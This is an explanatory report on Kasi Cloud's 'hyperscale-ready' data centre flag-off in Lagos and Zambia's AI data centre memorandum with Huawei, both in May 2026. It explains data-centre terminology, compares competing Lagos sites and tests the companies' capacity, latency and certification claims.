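# Nigeria's "hyperscale-ready" AI data centre in Lagos and Zambia's AI data centre agreement with Huawei

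## Two announcements in May 2026 and the terms they use

In the second half of May 2026, a company in Nigeria and a government agency in Zambia each announced a step towards a data centre for artificial intelligence (AI). A data centre is a building that houses computers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. In Lagos, Kasi Cloud, a company part-owned by Nigeria's sovereign wealth fund, held a ceremony for the first building on its campus. In Lusaka, Zambia's e-government agency signed a memorandum with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, that covers a national AI data centre. Speakers at both events talked about keeping data and computing in their own country. They also used many industry terms, some fairly exact and others loose enough to describe a building at almost any stage of completion.

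### What happened in Lagos and Lusaka

The Lagos ceremony took place on Tuesday 19 May in the Maiyegun area of Lekki, a coastal district of the city. Kasi Cloud (2026) called it a "flag-off", Nigerian usage for a formal launch, and announced in its press release that it was commissioning a carrier-neutral data centre site, the first in West Africa to be "hyperscale-ready" and "AI-capable". Babajide Sanwo-Olu, the governor of Lagos State, officiated. The finance minister, Taiwo Oyedele, attended, as did Aminu Umar-Sadiq, head of the Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority (NSIA), the national wealth fund and an early investor in the company. *Kasi Cloud unveils 100MW data centre* (Akintaro, 2026), a report for the Nigerian business outlet Nairametrics, also dates the ceremony to that Tuesday. Kasi Cloud calls the building LOS1, but other operators in Lagos use that name too, so "Kasi LOS1"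 is less ambiguous.

A week later, on Tuesday 26 May, the Smart Zambia Institute, which runs the Zambian state's digital services, signed its memorandum with Huawei at the Mulungushi International Conference Centre in Lusaka. The signing took place at the Zambia Mobile Congress, an industry gathering that Vice President Mutale Nalumango opened. The date is inferred from Lusaka Times' *Govt. launches 2026 Zambia Mobile Congress* (2026), which appeared on 26 May, and ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026), which places the signing on a Tuesday. Zambia Monitor's *Zambia targets digital hub status as govt signs AI partnership with Huawei* (2026) identifies the other party as Huawei's local company, Huawei Technologies Zambia. Besides the data centre, the memorandum covers AI-powered services in all 25 ministries and the training of 5,000 Zambian technology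 professionals by 2028.

The Zambian document is a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of intended cooperation that usually does not legally require the parties to build or pay for anything.

### Who owns the computers

A data centre contains servers (computers that do work for other computers), storage devices and network equipment. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows down to avoid damage, so cooling matters almost as much as the power supply. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), from the US Congress's research service, puts computing equipment at roughly half of a data centre's electricity demand and cooling at about another 40%. Lighting, security and losses in the wiring account for the rest.

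A large company can build a data centre for its own machines. Most others rent, and what they rent varies a lot.

In colocation, the customer brings its own computers and rents space, power and cooling. The operator manages the building and each tenant manages its own servers, according to *Data Centers*, from the engineering association IEEE. A Lagos bank that owns a few dozen servers and does not want to run diesel generators would be a natural customer. Colocation on this small scale is called retail colocation. *Hyperscale vs. Colocation* (2020), from Equinix, a colocation operator with several sites in Lagos, gives 12, 24 or 36 months as the typical contract length.

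Wholesale leasing is colocation on a much larger scale. The operator Stream Data Centers defines it as one tenant taking a dedicated suite, a hall or an entire building, and Equinix puts the usual lease at 5 to 20 years. For example, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, might lease a whole floor in a city where it would rather not build. Kasi Cloud hopes to attract both colocation and wholesale tenants. Its founder and chief executive, Johnson Agogbua, told reporters that one floor is for customers who want anything from a single machine to a full aisle, and that the upper floors are for companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to The Issues Magazine's *Firm unveils first phase of 100MW data centre*. He described those three as his intended market but did not name them as tenants.

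A cloud customer owns no machines and instead rents computing over the internet from a provider that owns or leases the hardware. In September 2026, for instance, AFRICLOUD, a cloud infrastructure company, opened a Lagos region and began to accept local currencies. An online shop in Abidjan can now run a server in Nigeria and pay in the currency it earns, without needing to know which building houses the server.

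These arrangements can be combined. A cloud provider may lease a hall wholesale from a colocation operator and then sell computing from it by the hour. A single server in Lagos then involves a landlord, a cloud company and the customer whose data it stores. Determining who "controls" that data requires considering all three, and possibly the laws of three different countries.

### Racks, chips and networks

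Servers sit in racks, metal cabinets about the size of a tall refrigerator. Rack density is the power that one rack draws, in kilowatts. It has risen steeply because of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Training and running AI models consists mostly of such calculations. An advanced GPU for AI data centres can draw up to 1,000 watts at full capacity, about four times as much as the general-purpose processor in an ordinary server, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026).

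Critical IT load is the electrical power available to the computers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling and power losses. Agogbua described it to reporters as the power for "the things that go to computers, routers and storage devices", and The Issues Magazine noted that he kept returning to the distinction. The distinction matters because, on the split that Lawson and colleagues give, a building that draws 10 megawatts (MW, or million watts) runs about 5 MW of computers, so an operator who quoted the total draw would double the building's apparent size. Engineers measure the overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total draw divided by the IT load, or 2 in this example.

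A hyperscaler is a company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that runs cloud services on very large numbers of servers. "Hyperscale" describes a building's size, and "hyperscale-ready" is an operator's claim that a hyperscaler could use the building.

Carrier-neutral means no single telecommunications company controls the connections into the building, so a tenant can choose among several networks and switch if one fails or raises its prices. Kasi Cloud plans a carrier-neutral hub where Nigerian telecoms operators can connect to the submarine cables that land nearby.

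### Why the industry counts megawatts

Floor area is a poor measure of a data centre's capacity because the power each rack uses varies widely. A hall with 100 racks at 5 kilowatts each needs 0.5 MW for its computers. The same hall with 100 racks at 50 kilowatts each needs 5 MW and has ten times as much heat to remove.

Counting servers has a similar problem, because one server can draw more than ten times as much power as another. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large AI model for eight hours on one machine with eight advanced GPUs. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time on average and together drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts. The same publication gives 150 to 350 watts for one major manufacturer's data centre processors in early 2025, so an ordinary server with two of them needs at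 most 0.7 kilowatts for its processors.

Power is the better measure of a data centre's size because it limits how much equipment can run there. An operator can add racks or replace old chips, but the machines together cannot draw more power than the building can supply and its cooling can handle. Three bills in the US Congress also use power to define which data centres they would cover, but their thresholds are 20, 50 and 100 MW, which suggests that there is no agreed definition of a large data centre.

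Megawatt figures can still mislead, because they may refer to total supply or only to critical IT load, and because capacity differs from use. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, pointed out that the industry tends to talk about nameplate capacity, the rated maximum, whereas researchers at her laboratory mostly report the electricity that data centres consume. A site that runs at a constant 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, while a site with the same nameplate capacity but only a few tenants uses a small fraction of that.

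The difference between what is planned and what is built also matters, especially for the Lagos announcement. In Akintaro's headline, Kasi Cloud unveils a 100 MW data centre. In the company's press release, 100 MW is roughly what the whole campus would offer "upon full development". The first data hall is 5.5 MW, as The Issues Magazine reported. Both figures come from the company, and they are consistent because one covers the whole campus and the other only the first hall. A figure in megawatts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the power is for and when it will be available.

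### From announcement to full building

Researchers who forecast electricity demand usually sort data centres into a few stages of development. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, draws on data for operating capacity, construction in progress and announced plans. These categories are enough for a national forecast. For a single project, it helps to also separate finished buildings from those with computers running, since a finished building can go a long time without doing any computing.

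An announced project is a stated intention, which may or may not have land, money and a grid connection behind it. Many announced projects never go further. Lawson and colleagues cite a study, prepared for an environmental advocacy group, which found that forecasts tend to overestimate how many data centres companies will build. Construction is easier to verify because people can see it on site.

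Commissioning is where the vocabulary gets slippery. To an engineer it means testing. ASHRAE, the American professional society for heating and cooling engineers, describes five levels:

1. The manufacturer tests components at the factory, before shipping them.
2. The team on site checks that the right equipment has arrived and that installers have fitted it properly.
3. Individual components and subsystems go through checks to confirm that they are ready to run.
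4. Each system runs under a range of conditions, to test its full performance.
5. All the systems run together.

The fifth level tests whether the generators, cooling and electrical switches work together, for instance when the grid fails. In Nigerian public life, however, to commission a building also means to inaugurate it, usually with a governor present. This can happen before the technical commissioning is finished.

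Kasi Cloud used "commissioning" in both senses in one press release. It announced the commissioning of the site, then wrote near the end that phased commissioning, systems integration and "customer readiness activities" would follow before full commercial operations.

Commercial operation begins when paying customers' computers run in the building under contract. Filling the building is a separate step, and customers can commit to most of the capacity before it opens. When the Singaporean group Singtel opened DC Tuas, a 58 MW site, customers had already committed to more than 90% of its capacity, according to Singtel's *Nxera opens Singapore's highest power-density, most energy efficient and multi-tenanted data centre*. Other operators build first and look for tenants afterwards, but their opening ceremonies look much the same.

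Some outside sources described Kasi LOS1 as further along than the company did. Developing Telecoms' *Kasi Cloud Datacenters completes hyperscale AI data centre in Lagos* uses "completes" in its headline, but the article describes a flag-off. The industry database Data Center Map, in *Kasi Cloud LOS1*, moved the site from "Under Construction" to "Operational" as of 26 May. Yet *Kasi Cloud* (2026), in the June issue of Data Centre Magazine, described the facility as "now preparing to onboard its first customers". Together with the press release, this places the building somewhere between construction and commercial operation in the weeks after the ceremony.

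The Zambian project is at a much earlier stage than the one in Lagos, where guests were shown a building. Zambia had a signed memorandum. Percy Chinyama, the coordinator of the Smart Zambia Institute, listed a joint feasibility study for the data centre among the memorandum's main elements, ITWeb Africa reported, and such a study normally comes before a decision to build. The vice president's office went further and spoke of the two parties investing together in the facility, according to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*, but even by that account the data centre has only been announced.

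### The claims

Umar-Sadiq of the NSIA called Kasi LOS1 "AI-ready and open for business". "AI-ready" means that the building can power and cool dense racks of AI chips, whether or not anyone has installed them. Kasi Cloud added that the site is hyperscale-ready and the first of its kind in West Africa, though whether it is the first depends heavily on how one defines the category.

Kasi Cloud and representatives of both governments also appealed to sovereignty. Kasi Cloud estimates that Nigerian enterprises spend $850 million a year on foreign cloud services, and it promises an alternative on Nigerian soil. Zambian officials want government data on local infrastructure, which they intend to develop with a Chinese supplier. A data centre's location does not settle whether the country controls the data stored there, or how much that control depends on who owns the equipment and who can repair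 it. Finally, Nalumango called the memorandum a "meaningful international partnership". Whether it is one depends on what Huawei and the Zambian state have each undertaken to do.

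## What was opened in Lagos

Johnson Agogbua and Mark Adams made the formal pitch for Kasi Cloud in early 2020, at a conference of the Pacific Telecommunications Council, an industry association. AI Magazine (2026) described their backgrounds in a mostly admiring profile. Agogbua had helped build early internet infrastructure at UUNET, one of the first commercial internet providers in the United States. He then led a team that helped design what became the Indian network Reliance Jio, and later worked at the hyperscaler Meta on bringing the next billion people online. Adams had been chief strategy officer at Equinix, a colocation landlord. They set out to build for very large tenants. According to the magazine, most Nigerian operators at the time worked from single plots or converted containers.

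The pandemic began soon after the pitch. Agogbua flew to Nigeria and spent the lockdown visiting sites and asking businesses what they needed, and the company then bought land in Maiyegun. The seed money came from the founders, several family offices and Meadow Lane, a firm formerly called DH Capital. NSIA invested in 2022 alongside the existing investors, and Data Centre Magazine reports that this round paid for site preparation. Agogbua told the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay that partners in the United States had "invested massively", but the company did not disclose the total. Its press releases for the 2022 and 2026 ceremonies do not give the size of NSIA's stake, so although the sovereign wealth fund is an owner, it is unclear whether it has much say in the company.

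### Four hectares or forty-two

Published figures for the size of the site differ by a factor of ten. Kasi Cloud (2022) put it at approximately 4 hectares and repeated that figure in 2026, and the June magazine profiles give 4.2. But Frank Eleanya, who toured the site in January 2026 for the Nigerian technology outlet TechCabal, reported 42 hectares in *Inside Kasi Cloud, Nigeria's first 100MW AI data centre in Lagos* (2026). Data Center Map also gives 42, but its description closely follows Eleanya's article, so it is probably not independent support.

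The most likely explanation for the 42-hectare figure is a lost decimal point. A site of 4.2 hectares, about the size of six football pitches, fits the design better, because a company with 42 hectares would have much less reason to stack its data halls on four floors.

### From groundbreaking to ceremony

Kasi Cloud held its groundbreaking on 19 April 2022. Governor Sanwo-Olu was the guest of honour, as he would be again four years later, and NSIA's then chief executive, Uche Orji, attended. The company described the event as the start of construction on a $250 million campus, but major construction did not begin until the second quarter of 2023, according to Eleanya. Design work may have caused part of the delay. In an interview with Emma Okonji for the newspaper ThisDay, *Agogbua: We Will Deliver World-class Data Centre Facilities*, Agogbua said his team needed two and a half years to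 settle on a design that could handle both ordinary and very dense racks, and to build to it.

Agogbua told Okonji that he hoped to launch before the second half of 2026. During the January tour, the company said it expected to complete 5.5 MW of capacity in April and begin commercial operations in the second quarter. Eleanya saw a building with exposed cabling and floors that still needed epoxy coating. The flag-off followed less than four months later, on 19 May.

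Kasi Cloud presents the building as local work. It told BusinessDay that its own engineers handled major parts of the final design and deployment. International consultants also took part. The company set up a training programme, Kasi Academy, after people doubted that Nigerian teams could design and run a project of this size. It has also bought land in Abuja and in Nigeria's South-South region, but chose to build in Lagos first.

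### Inside the building

Four of Kasi LOS1's six floors are for data halls, the rooms where the racks stand, with two halls on each floor. Agogbua told Okonji that these four floors share nothing except the building, so each works as a separate data centre, and that a customer with machines on several floors would have different "availability zones". The cloud industry uses that term for locations that should keep running when one of the others fails. The separation is useful if, for example, a pump or a switchboard breaks on one floor. It offers much less protection against a serious fire or flood, which could close all four floors at once, so a bank that wanted a proper backup would still need a second site.

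Eleanya noticed high ceilings, wide corridors and thick, closely spaced columns, which are unusual proportions for an office-like block. One reason is the size of the equipment the founders had in mind. Agogbua drew on his time at Meta, where racks can stand 2.73 metres tall, AI Magazine reported. The floors have drainage channels because, as he told his visitors, a pipe will burst sooner or later.

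The company's figures for how many racks fit are harder to reconcile. Agogbua told Okonji that each floor can take 1,100 to 1,400. Techeconomy's *Kasi Cloud Set to Commission its AI-ready LOS1 Data Centre* (2026), published the day before the ceremony, gives 400 to 760 racks per floor in the main halls and 160 in high-density halls, or 560 to 920 in total. Techeconomy filed it under "Brand Content", so it is best read as the company's own account. The lower range is easier to believe. A floor with 8 MW of critical IT load can power 1,000 racks at 8 kW each, the starting density Agogbua gave in the interview, but 1,400 racks at that density would need 11.2 MW. The higher count may describe how many cabinets physically fit, or assume that many of them draw very little power.

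The ground floor, which Kasi Cloud calls the ecosystem floor, is for small customers. The floors meant for hyperscalers are above it. A large customer may take an entire floor and have its power, cooling and security built to order, which can take months. Kasi Cloud therefore plans to complete and test the core systems and adapt the rest as tenants arrive. If it finished every floor in advance, it would have to tear out new work.

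Agogbua held design sessions with hyperscalers, according to AI Magazine. These sessions make it more plausible that the halls suit them, but the companies may have advised on the design without intending to rent space.

### Cables, meeting rooms for networks, and 50 milliseconds

The building has space for two meet-me rooms, one on the north side and one on the south. In a meet-me room, telecoms operators and tenants bring their cables to shared panels and connect directly to one another. A payments company could run a short cable from its rack to a mobile operator's equipment instead of sending traffic across the city. With two rooms, connections can survive the loss of one. In January, Eleanya described both rooms as planned. By June, AI Magazine reported that Kasi had built them, and cited a senior network executive who compared each to an entire existing data centre in Lagos. Agogbua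 had made a similar comparison during the January tour.

The location is an advantage because several submarine cables come ashore along this stretch of coast, including Google's Equiano and 2Africa, which was built by a group of companies including Meta. Kasi Cloud is inconsistent about the number, putting the campus next to six landing stations in one place and six cable systems in another. A landing station is the building where a cable comes ashore, and one station can serve several cables. The campus also needs connections to the cables. Agogbua told Okonji that conduits link it to the landing stations and to the national fibre network, and the company has buried its ducts 1.8 metres deep, with four separate routes into the building. But a conduit is only a pipe, and it can't carry data until an operator pulls fibre through it and installs equipment at both ends. Another data centre,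 OADC Lagos, is 1.41 kilometres away, according to Data Center Map.

Kasi Cloud also promises "sub-50ms latency for in-country workloads". Latency is the delay before data arrives, and engineers usually measure it as a round trip from user to server and back. The company did not explain how it got the number, which two points it applies to, or whether it meant a round trip.

Some arithmetic shows how hard the claim is to meet. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. Maiduguri, in the far north-east of Nigeria, is about 1,200 kilometres from Lagos in a straight line, so a signal needs about 12 milliseconds to go there and back. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, but even twice that time is only 24 milliseconds. London is about 5,000 kilometres from Lagos, so the round trip would take about 50 milliseconds in a straight line and longer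 along the actual cable route.

So 50 milliseconds is roughly the boundary between hosting in Nigeria and hosting in Europe, and almost any well-connected data centre in Lagos should be able to beat it. The company's figure mostly reflects the building's location, though Akintaro reported it as placing the building among the most advanced in the region.

Traffic between a user in Nigeria and a tenant of the data centre may travel to an exchange in Europe and back if the user's mobile operator and the tenant's network have no direct link in Nigeria. The meet-me rooms could prevent this, but only for networks present in the data centre.

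### Four sizes of data centre

Four different capacity figures circulate for the project, and all of them come from the company. They fit together as follows.

| What the figure covers | Critical IT load | How the company arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| First data hall | 5.5 MW | Initial equipment on one floor, due in April 2026 |
| One data floor | 8 MW | The same floor after an upgrade |
| Kasi LOS1 | 32 MW | Four data floors at 8 MW each |
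| Whole campus | About 100 MW | Roughly three buildings of 32 MW |

The first hall provides about 17% of the building's eventual capacity and 5.5% of the campus's. Any capacity beyond the first row depends on further spending, and the last row also depends on buildings that have not been built.

The number of future buildings is also a bit uncertain. Kasi Cloud has a permit for four, and the Techeconomy text still called Kasi LOS1 the first of four. But four buildings at 32 MW each would need 128 MW, and Ngozika Agogbua, the company's marketing and sales director, told Eleanya's group that with the present division of power "we can only get about three". The company could still build a fourth if it gave some buildings less power.

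At a briefing on the Saturday before the ceremony, the company told reporters that the first deployment includes a 5.5 MW data hall and a 7.5 MW ecosystem floor, The Issues Magazine reported. BusinessDay gives the same figures and says the 7.5 MW is "allocated" to the ground floor. Taken literally, the first phase would total 13 MW, more than twice what the company described in January.

There are at least three ways to read this. The ecosystem floor may be additional to the four data floors, which would bring the building's total to 39.5 MW and put three such buildings over the campus limit. It may instead be one of the four, at slightly less than the standard 8 MW, with the 5.5 MW hall on another floor. Or the two figures may overlap, if the company reserved 7.5 MW for the ground floor and equipped 5.5 MW of it first. This last reading would match the January plan, in which the first 5.5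 MW was to occupy a floor with room to grow, but it is harder to reconcile with reports that list the hall and the floor as separate items.

The company has not published anything that settles the matter. The safer figure for the capacity it planned to have ready in 2026 is 5.5 MW, which appears in both the January schedule and the May briefing. An allocation of 7.5 MW does not necessarily mean that the generators, cooling units and switchgear for it are in place.

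Trade press reports disagreed on whether the company had disclosed the building's IT capacity. Oladimeji (2026), in *Kasi Cloud & Data Centers Opens Initial Phase of 100MW Facility*, a report for the data centre site Baxtel, wrote that it had not. The press release gives a capacity only for the campus, but reporters who attended the Saturday briefing in Lagos heard more.

### Was it open?

News outlets disagreed about whether the ceremony marked the data centre's opening or the start of its construction. TechTrendsKE's *West Africa's First Hyperscale-Ready Data Centre Opens in Lagos* (2026) announced an opening, and Oladimeji called Kasi LOS1 the first building on the site "to become operational". Esther Speak, a reporter for Villpress, took "flagged off" to mean the start of work and wrote that Kasi Cloud had flagged off construction.

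The number of headlines is not much help, because many of the stories rest on the same release. Some of the quotations are also older than the ceremony. Akintaro reported that Sanwo-Olu made a remark about Lagos's "Centre of Excellence" status at the flag-off, but the governor had made it at a conference in 2021, and Kasi Cloud had already used it in its groundbreaking release. Akintaro also attributed to Umar-Sadiq, the current head of NSIA, a statement that matches, word for word, part of what his predecessor, Orji, said in 2022. Umar-Sadiq may have repeated Orji's words, but it is more plausible that someone copied the old quotation.

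The case for "opened" is that a colocation company is a landlord, and a landlord can reasonably call a building open once prospective tenants can inspect it and sign leases. Umar-Sadiq's phrase "open for business" fits that sense. So does the plan to fit out floors for each large customer, which leaves most of the building unfinished on the first day by design.

Kasi Cloud wrote of a transition "from construction into operational readiness", with technical commissioning still ahead. It did not claim that customers could already bring in servers and switch them on, which is what most people would take "opened" to mean. Few banks would move their machines in before commissioning was complete. The company had scheduled commercial operations for the second quarter of 2026, and they had therefore not begun by the middle of that quarter.

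Little information has emerged since then. Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no named tenant, no report of customers' servers or AI chips in the halls, and no announcement that commercial service has begun. This is weak evidence that the building is empty, because large cloud companies often don't disclose where they rent, and a local firm renting two racks is too small a customer to make the news. Still, a company that invited a governor and a finance minister to its flag-off would probably want to publicise its first live customer, and more than six months have passed.

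Nigeria's central bank has ordered banks, fintech firms and payment companies to move their transaction data from servers abroad to data centres inside the country by 1 January 2027, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's data centres face major test under CBN's local hosting mandate*. The ecosystem floor is meant for customers like these, and 5.5 MW would be enough for several hundred ordinary racks. But a bank that has to meet the deadline needs a hall that is already running, and Kasi Cloud has competitors in Lagos with running halls.

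## What "hyperscale-ready" means and whether the site was first

Whether Kasi LOS1 was the first "hyperscale-ready" site in West Africa depends on what counts as hyperscale, and the industry has no official definition. Some people define it by the number of servers and floor area, others by megawatts, and others by who uses the building. The answer also depends on whether one judges the first hall, the finished building or the whole campus.

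### Servers, megawatts and tenants

The market research firm IDC requires a hyperscale data centre to have at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet (about 930 square metres), according to Powell and Smalley's IBM explainer, *What is a hyperscale data center?* The floor area is easy to reach. Rack Centre, a competitor in Lagos, offers 255 racks in 600 square metres at its older site. At that spacing, 560 racks, the lowest published count for one floor of Kasi LOS1, would need about 1,300 square metres.

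Kasi LOS1 could pass the server-count test with ordinary servers but fail it with the AI machines it was built for. If an ordinary server draws about 1 kilowatt in total, the first hall's 5.5 MW could run about 5,500 of them, just enough to pass once the hall is full. A machine with eight advanced GPUs needs about 8 kilowatts for the GPUs alone, so the hall could run fewer than 700, and the finished building's 32 MW only about 4,000.

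It isn't clear what IDC's threshold measures. Powell and Smalley apply it to a building, while another explainer, from IBM (2024), applies the same numbers to a company.

Definitions based on power vary just as much. Data Center Dynamics' *What is a hyperscale data center?* reports a consensus on the same 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, plus at least 40 MW. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* gives a higher figure. It reports that a conventional data centre draws around 10 to 25 MW, while a hyperscale one for AI can have 100 MW or more. Powell and Smalley also give "over 100MW", but note that their size classes are unofficial. Companies that use hyperscale data centres may need hundreds of megawatts, according to Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2024).

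These thresholds imply very different sizes. Five thousand ordinary servers need about 5 MW, so a building can meet IDC's minimum with a twentieth of the power that Powell and Smalley give for the same class.

Data Center Dynamics does not specify whether its 40 MW threshold includes cooling, which determines whether Kasi LOS1 qualifies. The finished building's 32 MW of critical IT load would fall short, but at the company's target PUE of 1.6 the building would draw about 51 MW in total and qualify. Estate Intel's property database entry, *Kasi Data Centre* (2022, since updated), lists the building at 40 MW. That is close to the 39.5 MW it would have if the ecosystem floor were in addition to the four data floors, but Estate Intel does not explain the number.

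The third approach defines a hyperscale data centre by its user. Data Center Dynamics names Amazon, Meta, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft as the operators of hyperscale data centres, and says such companies either build their own or lease from specialists. On this view, a building of any size becomes part of a hyperscale network only when one of them moves in. Kasi Cloud has not named any of them as a tenant.

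| Test | First hall (5.5 MW) | Finished building (32 MW) | Planned campus (about 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet | Passes if full of ordinary servers, fails if full of AI machines | Same | Passes |
| 40 MW | Fails | Passes only if cooling and losses count | Passes |
| 100 MW | Fails | Fails | Borderline on IT load, passes on total power |
| A hyperscaler as operator or tenant | None named | None named | None named |

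### What "ready" adds and takes away

"Hyperscale-ready" is a claim about a data centre's design. The operator doesn't need to have a hyperscaler as a tenant, and arguably doesn't need the megawatts yet, but it should be able to show that a hyperscaler could move in without rebuilding the facility.

Data Center Dynamics treats the ability to grow quickly, typically by several megawatts a year, as a defining feature of a hyperscale site. Kasi LOS1 has a reasonable case for meeting this criterion, because the company can fit out its 8 MW floors one at a time and Agogbua worked on the design with hyperscalers. But almost all the evidence comes from the company, and nobody outside it has published an assessment.

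Outside standards cover parts of what "hyperscale-ready" could mean. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that Facebook led, publishes designs for the kind of racks hyperscalers use and a checklist for buildings meant to house them. Kao Data (2018), a British operator, earned the label "OCP-Ready" by auditing its own London site against that checklist. A self-audit is weak evidence, but a customer can read the checklist and look for mistakes. Kasi Cloud's launch release does not mention a comparable checklist for "hyperscale-ready".

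Because there is no checklist for "hyperscale", operators can use the word loosely. Open Access Data Centres, for example, used "hyperscale core" for a site in Kinshasa that can supply 2 MW.

### Following Tier III and holding a certificate

Reliability is easier to check. The Uptime Institute, a certification company, grades data centres from Tier I to Tier IV. A Tier III site has more than one path for power and cooling, so staff can take any part out of service for maintenance while the computers keep running. Techeconomy's *MTN Nigeria's Dabengwa Data Centre Achieves Tier III Certification for Constructed Facility* (2025) gives the expected availability as 99.982%, or at most 1.6 hours of downtime a year. Tier IV sites should also keep running through unexpected equipment failures, with availability of 99.995%, or about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

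An operator can get an Uptime certificate first for a data centre's design documents and then for the facility as built. MTN Nigeria, the mobile operator, obtained both for its Dabengwa data centre in Lagos. Techeconomy described it in September 2025 as one of only four sites in Nigeria with this recognition. Galaxy Backbone, which runs digital infrastructure for the federal government, has a Tier III certificate for a constructed site in Abuja and a Tier IV certificate for one in Kano.

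TIA-942 is a separate standard, from the American Telecommunications Industry Association, and its certificates use the term "Rated-3". One example is Global Data Center Engineering's *Certificate of Conformance* (2026) for a data centre in Karachi. It names the building and the edition of the standard, applies only to design documents, and lists the four areas the assessors covered: architecture, telecoms, electrical and mechanical. It expires after a year, and anyone can look it up in a public register.

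Kasi Cloud describes its campus only as "aligned with" a standard, and two versions of its launch release name different ones. The version it placed as a paid post on the Nigerian site Techpoint Africa cites "Uptime Institute Tier III standards". The version on NSIA's website cites "TIA 942 Tier III standards", which combines the TIA standard's name with Uptime's vocabulary.

A building could satisfy both, so the mismatch does not show that the engineering is poor. But neither version mentions a certificate. A design certificate requires only documents, so the building being unfinished doesn't fully explain the omission. Khazna, an operator in the United Arab Emirates, obtained one for a 100 MW AI site with 20 halls of 5 MW each, according to Channel Post MEA's *Khazna Awarded Tier III Certification for Ajman Data Center in UAE*. A Nigerian bank that wants assurance about Kasi LOS1 would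 have to ask for the drawings and test results and pay its own engineers to review them.

### The competitors in Lagos

At least two operators had opened large sites in Lagos for the same kind of customer before Kasi Cloud held its ceremony.

Africa Data Centres opened a 10 MW facility that it said would serve hyperscale customers, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Africa Data Centres unveils 10MW data centre in Lagos*. The announcement is undated but mentions the recent launch of the parent group, Cassava Technologies, which points to late 2021. Stephane Duproz, then chief executive of Africa Data Centres, said that hyperscalers already used the company's facilities, though he may have meant those in other countries. The announcement does not distinguish the capacity running at opening from the building's eventual capacity.

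Rack Centre's second Lagos building, LGS2, is a more direct challenge to Kasi Cloud's later claim. The headline of Aimuengheuwa (2025), *Rack Centre to Launch W/Africa's First 12MW AI-Ready Hyperscale Data Centre*, is very close to that claim. Rack Centre officially commissioned the building on 10 April 2025 (Rack Centre, 2025), more than 13 months before the Kasi ceremony. Governor Sanwo-Olu sent his deputy chief of staff to give the keynote. The company used the phrase "Hyperscale & AI-ready" to advertise the launch on its website.

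LGS2 has six halls of 2 MW each. Its specifications include ceilings high enough for 70-unit racks, which are taller than the 58-unit racks Agogbua knew from Meta. The overlap therefore extends beyond marketing to technical specifications. Rack Centre says it has a Tier III certificate for a constructed facility, but its list of certificates for LGS2 includes none from Uptime. The Tier III award may belong to the older building, LGS1.

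The evidence on two other sites is less clear. Airtel, another mobile operator, is building a data centre under its Nxtra brand at Eko Atlantic, a district on reclaimed land in Lagos. The 38 MW usually quoted for the site is total power, according to Intelligent Data Centres' *Airtel Africa commences construction of Nxtra by Airtel's first data centre*. At the planned PUE of 1.3, that leaves about 29 MW for computers, a little less than at the finished Kasi LOS1. Airtel expected to open the site by the first quarter of 2026, and Techeconomy's *Airtel Nigeria Grows Network Close to 17,000 Sites* (2026) described it in February as near launch.

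Baxtel's *Airtel Nigeria*, an industry directory entry, lists the site as fully operational and completed in that quarter. But it also lists over 3,000 racks at 25 kilowatts each, which together would need 75 MW, about twice the site's planned power. Another directory, Data Center Map, describes the site only as "expected to be operational by 2026". Airtel Africa's *Results for quarter ended 30 June 2026* (2026) lists significant updates, including a share buyback and a Nigerian spectrum licence, but no data centre opening. The site may have opened without publicity, but Baxtel's entry alone is weak evidence that it did.

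Equinix announced its LG3 site in November 2025 and planned to open it in the first quarter of 2026, but it has not clearly confirmed the opening. Equinix (2025) gave a cost of $22 million but no capacity in megawatts. According to Arbiterz's *Rack Centre Launches Nigeria's Most Advanced Data Facility, Signaling Digital Ambitions*, LGS2 cost $120 million for 12 MW, or $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, $22 million would buy a little over 2 MW.

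| Site | Opening | IT load in service | Planned IT load | Reliability certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Data Centres, Lagos | Probably late 2021 | Not stated separately | 10 MW (may be total power) | None in its announcement |
| Rack Centre LGS2 | 10 April 2025 | 12 MW available | 12 MW | No Uptime Tier listed |
| MTN Dabengwa | July 2025 | Not stated; 96 containers in phase one | Not stated | Uptime Tier III, constructed facility |
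| Airtel Nxtra, Lagos | Due early 2026, unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | About 29 MW (38 MW total power) | No Uptime Tier announced |
| Equinix LG3 | Due early 2026, unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not stated | None in its announcement |
| Kasi LOS1 | Ceremony on 19 May 2026 | 5.5 MW planned for 2026, service unconfirmed | 32 MW | None announced |

Digital Parks Africa, a South African operator, also plans to compete in Lagos. It wants a Tier IV certificate for a constructed site there but has not given a date or a capacity, according to Tanner's *Digital Parks Africa to build Tier IV carrier-neutral data centre in Lagos*.

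### How much capacity Nigeria has

Estimates of Nigeria's total data centre capacity run from below 30 MW to about 50 MW. The low end is consistent with Aimuengheuwa's report that Lars Johannisson, Rack Centre's chief executive, told reporters in March 2025 that the 12 MW of LGS2 would essentially double the country's existing capacity. That implies about 12 MW before the launch and 24 MW after it.

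He was probably counting conservatively. Rack Centre's older building has 1.5 MW and Africa Data Centres advertises 10 MW, which would leave only 0.5 MW of his total for Equinix, Digital Realty, the government and all other operators. Either the true total was higher or much of the advertised capacity did not have equipment installed yet.

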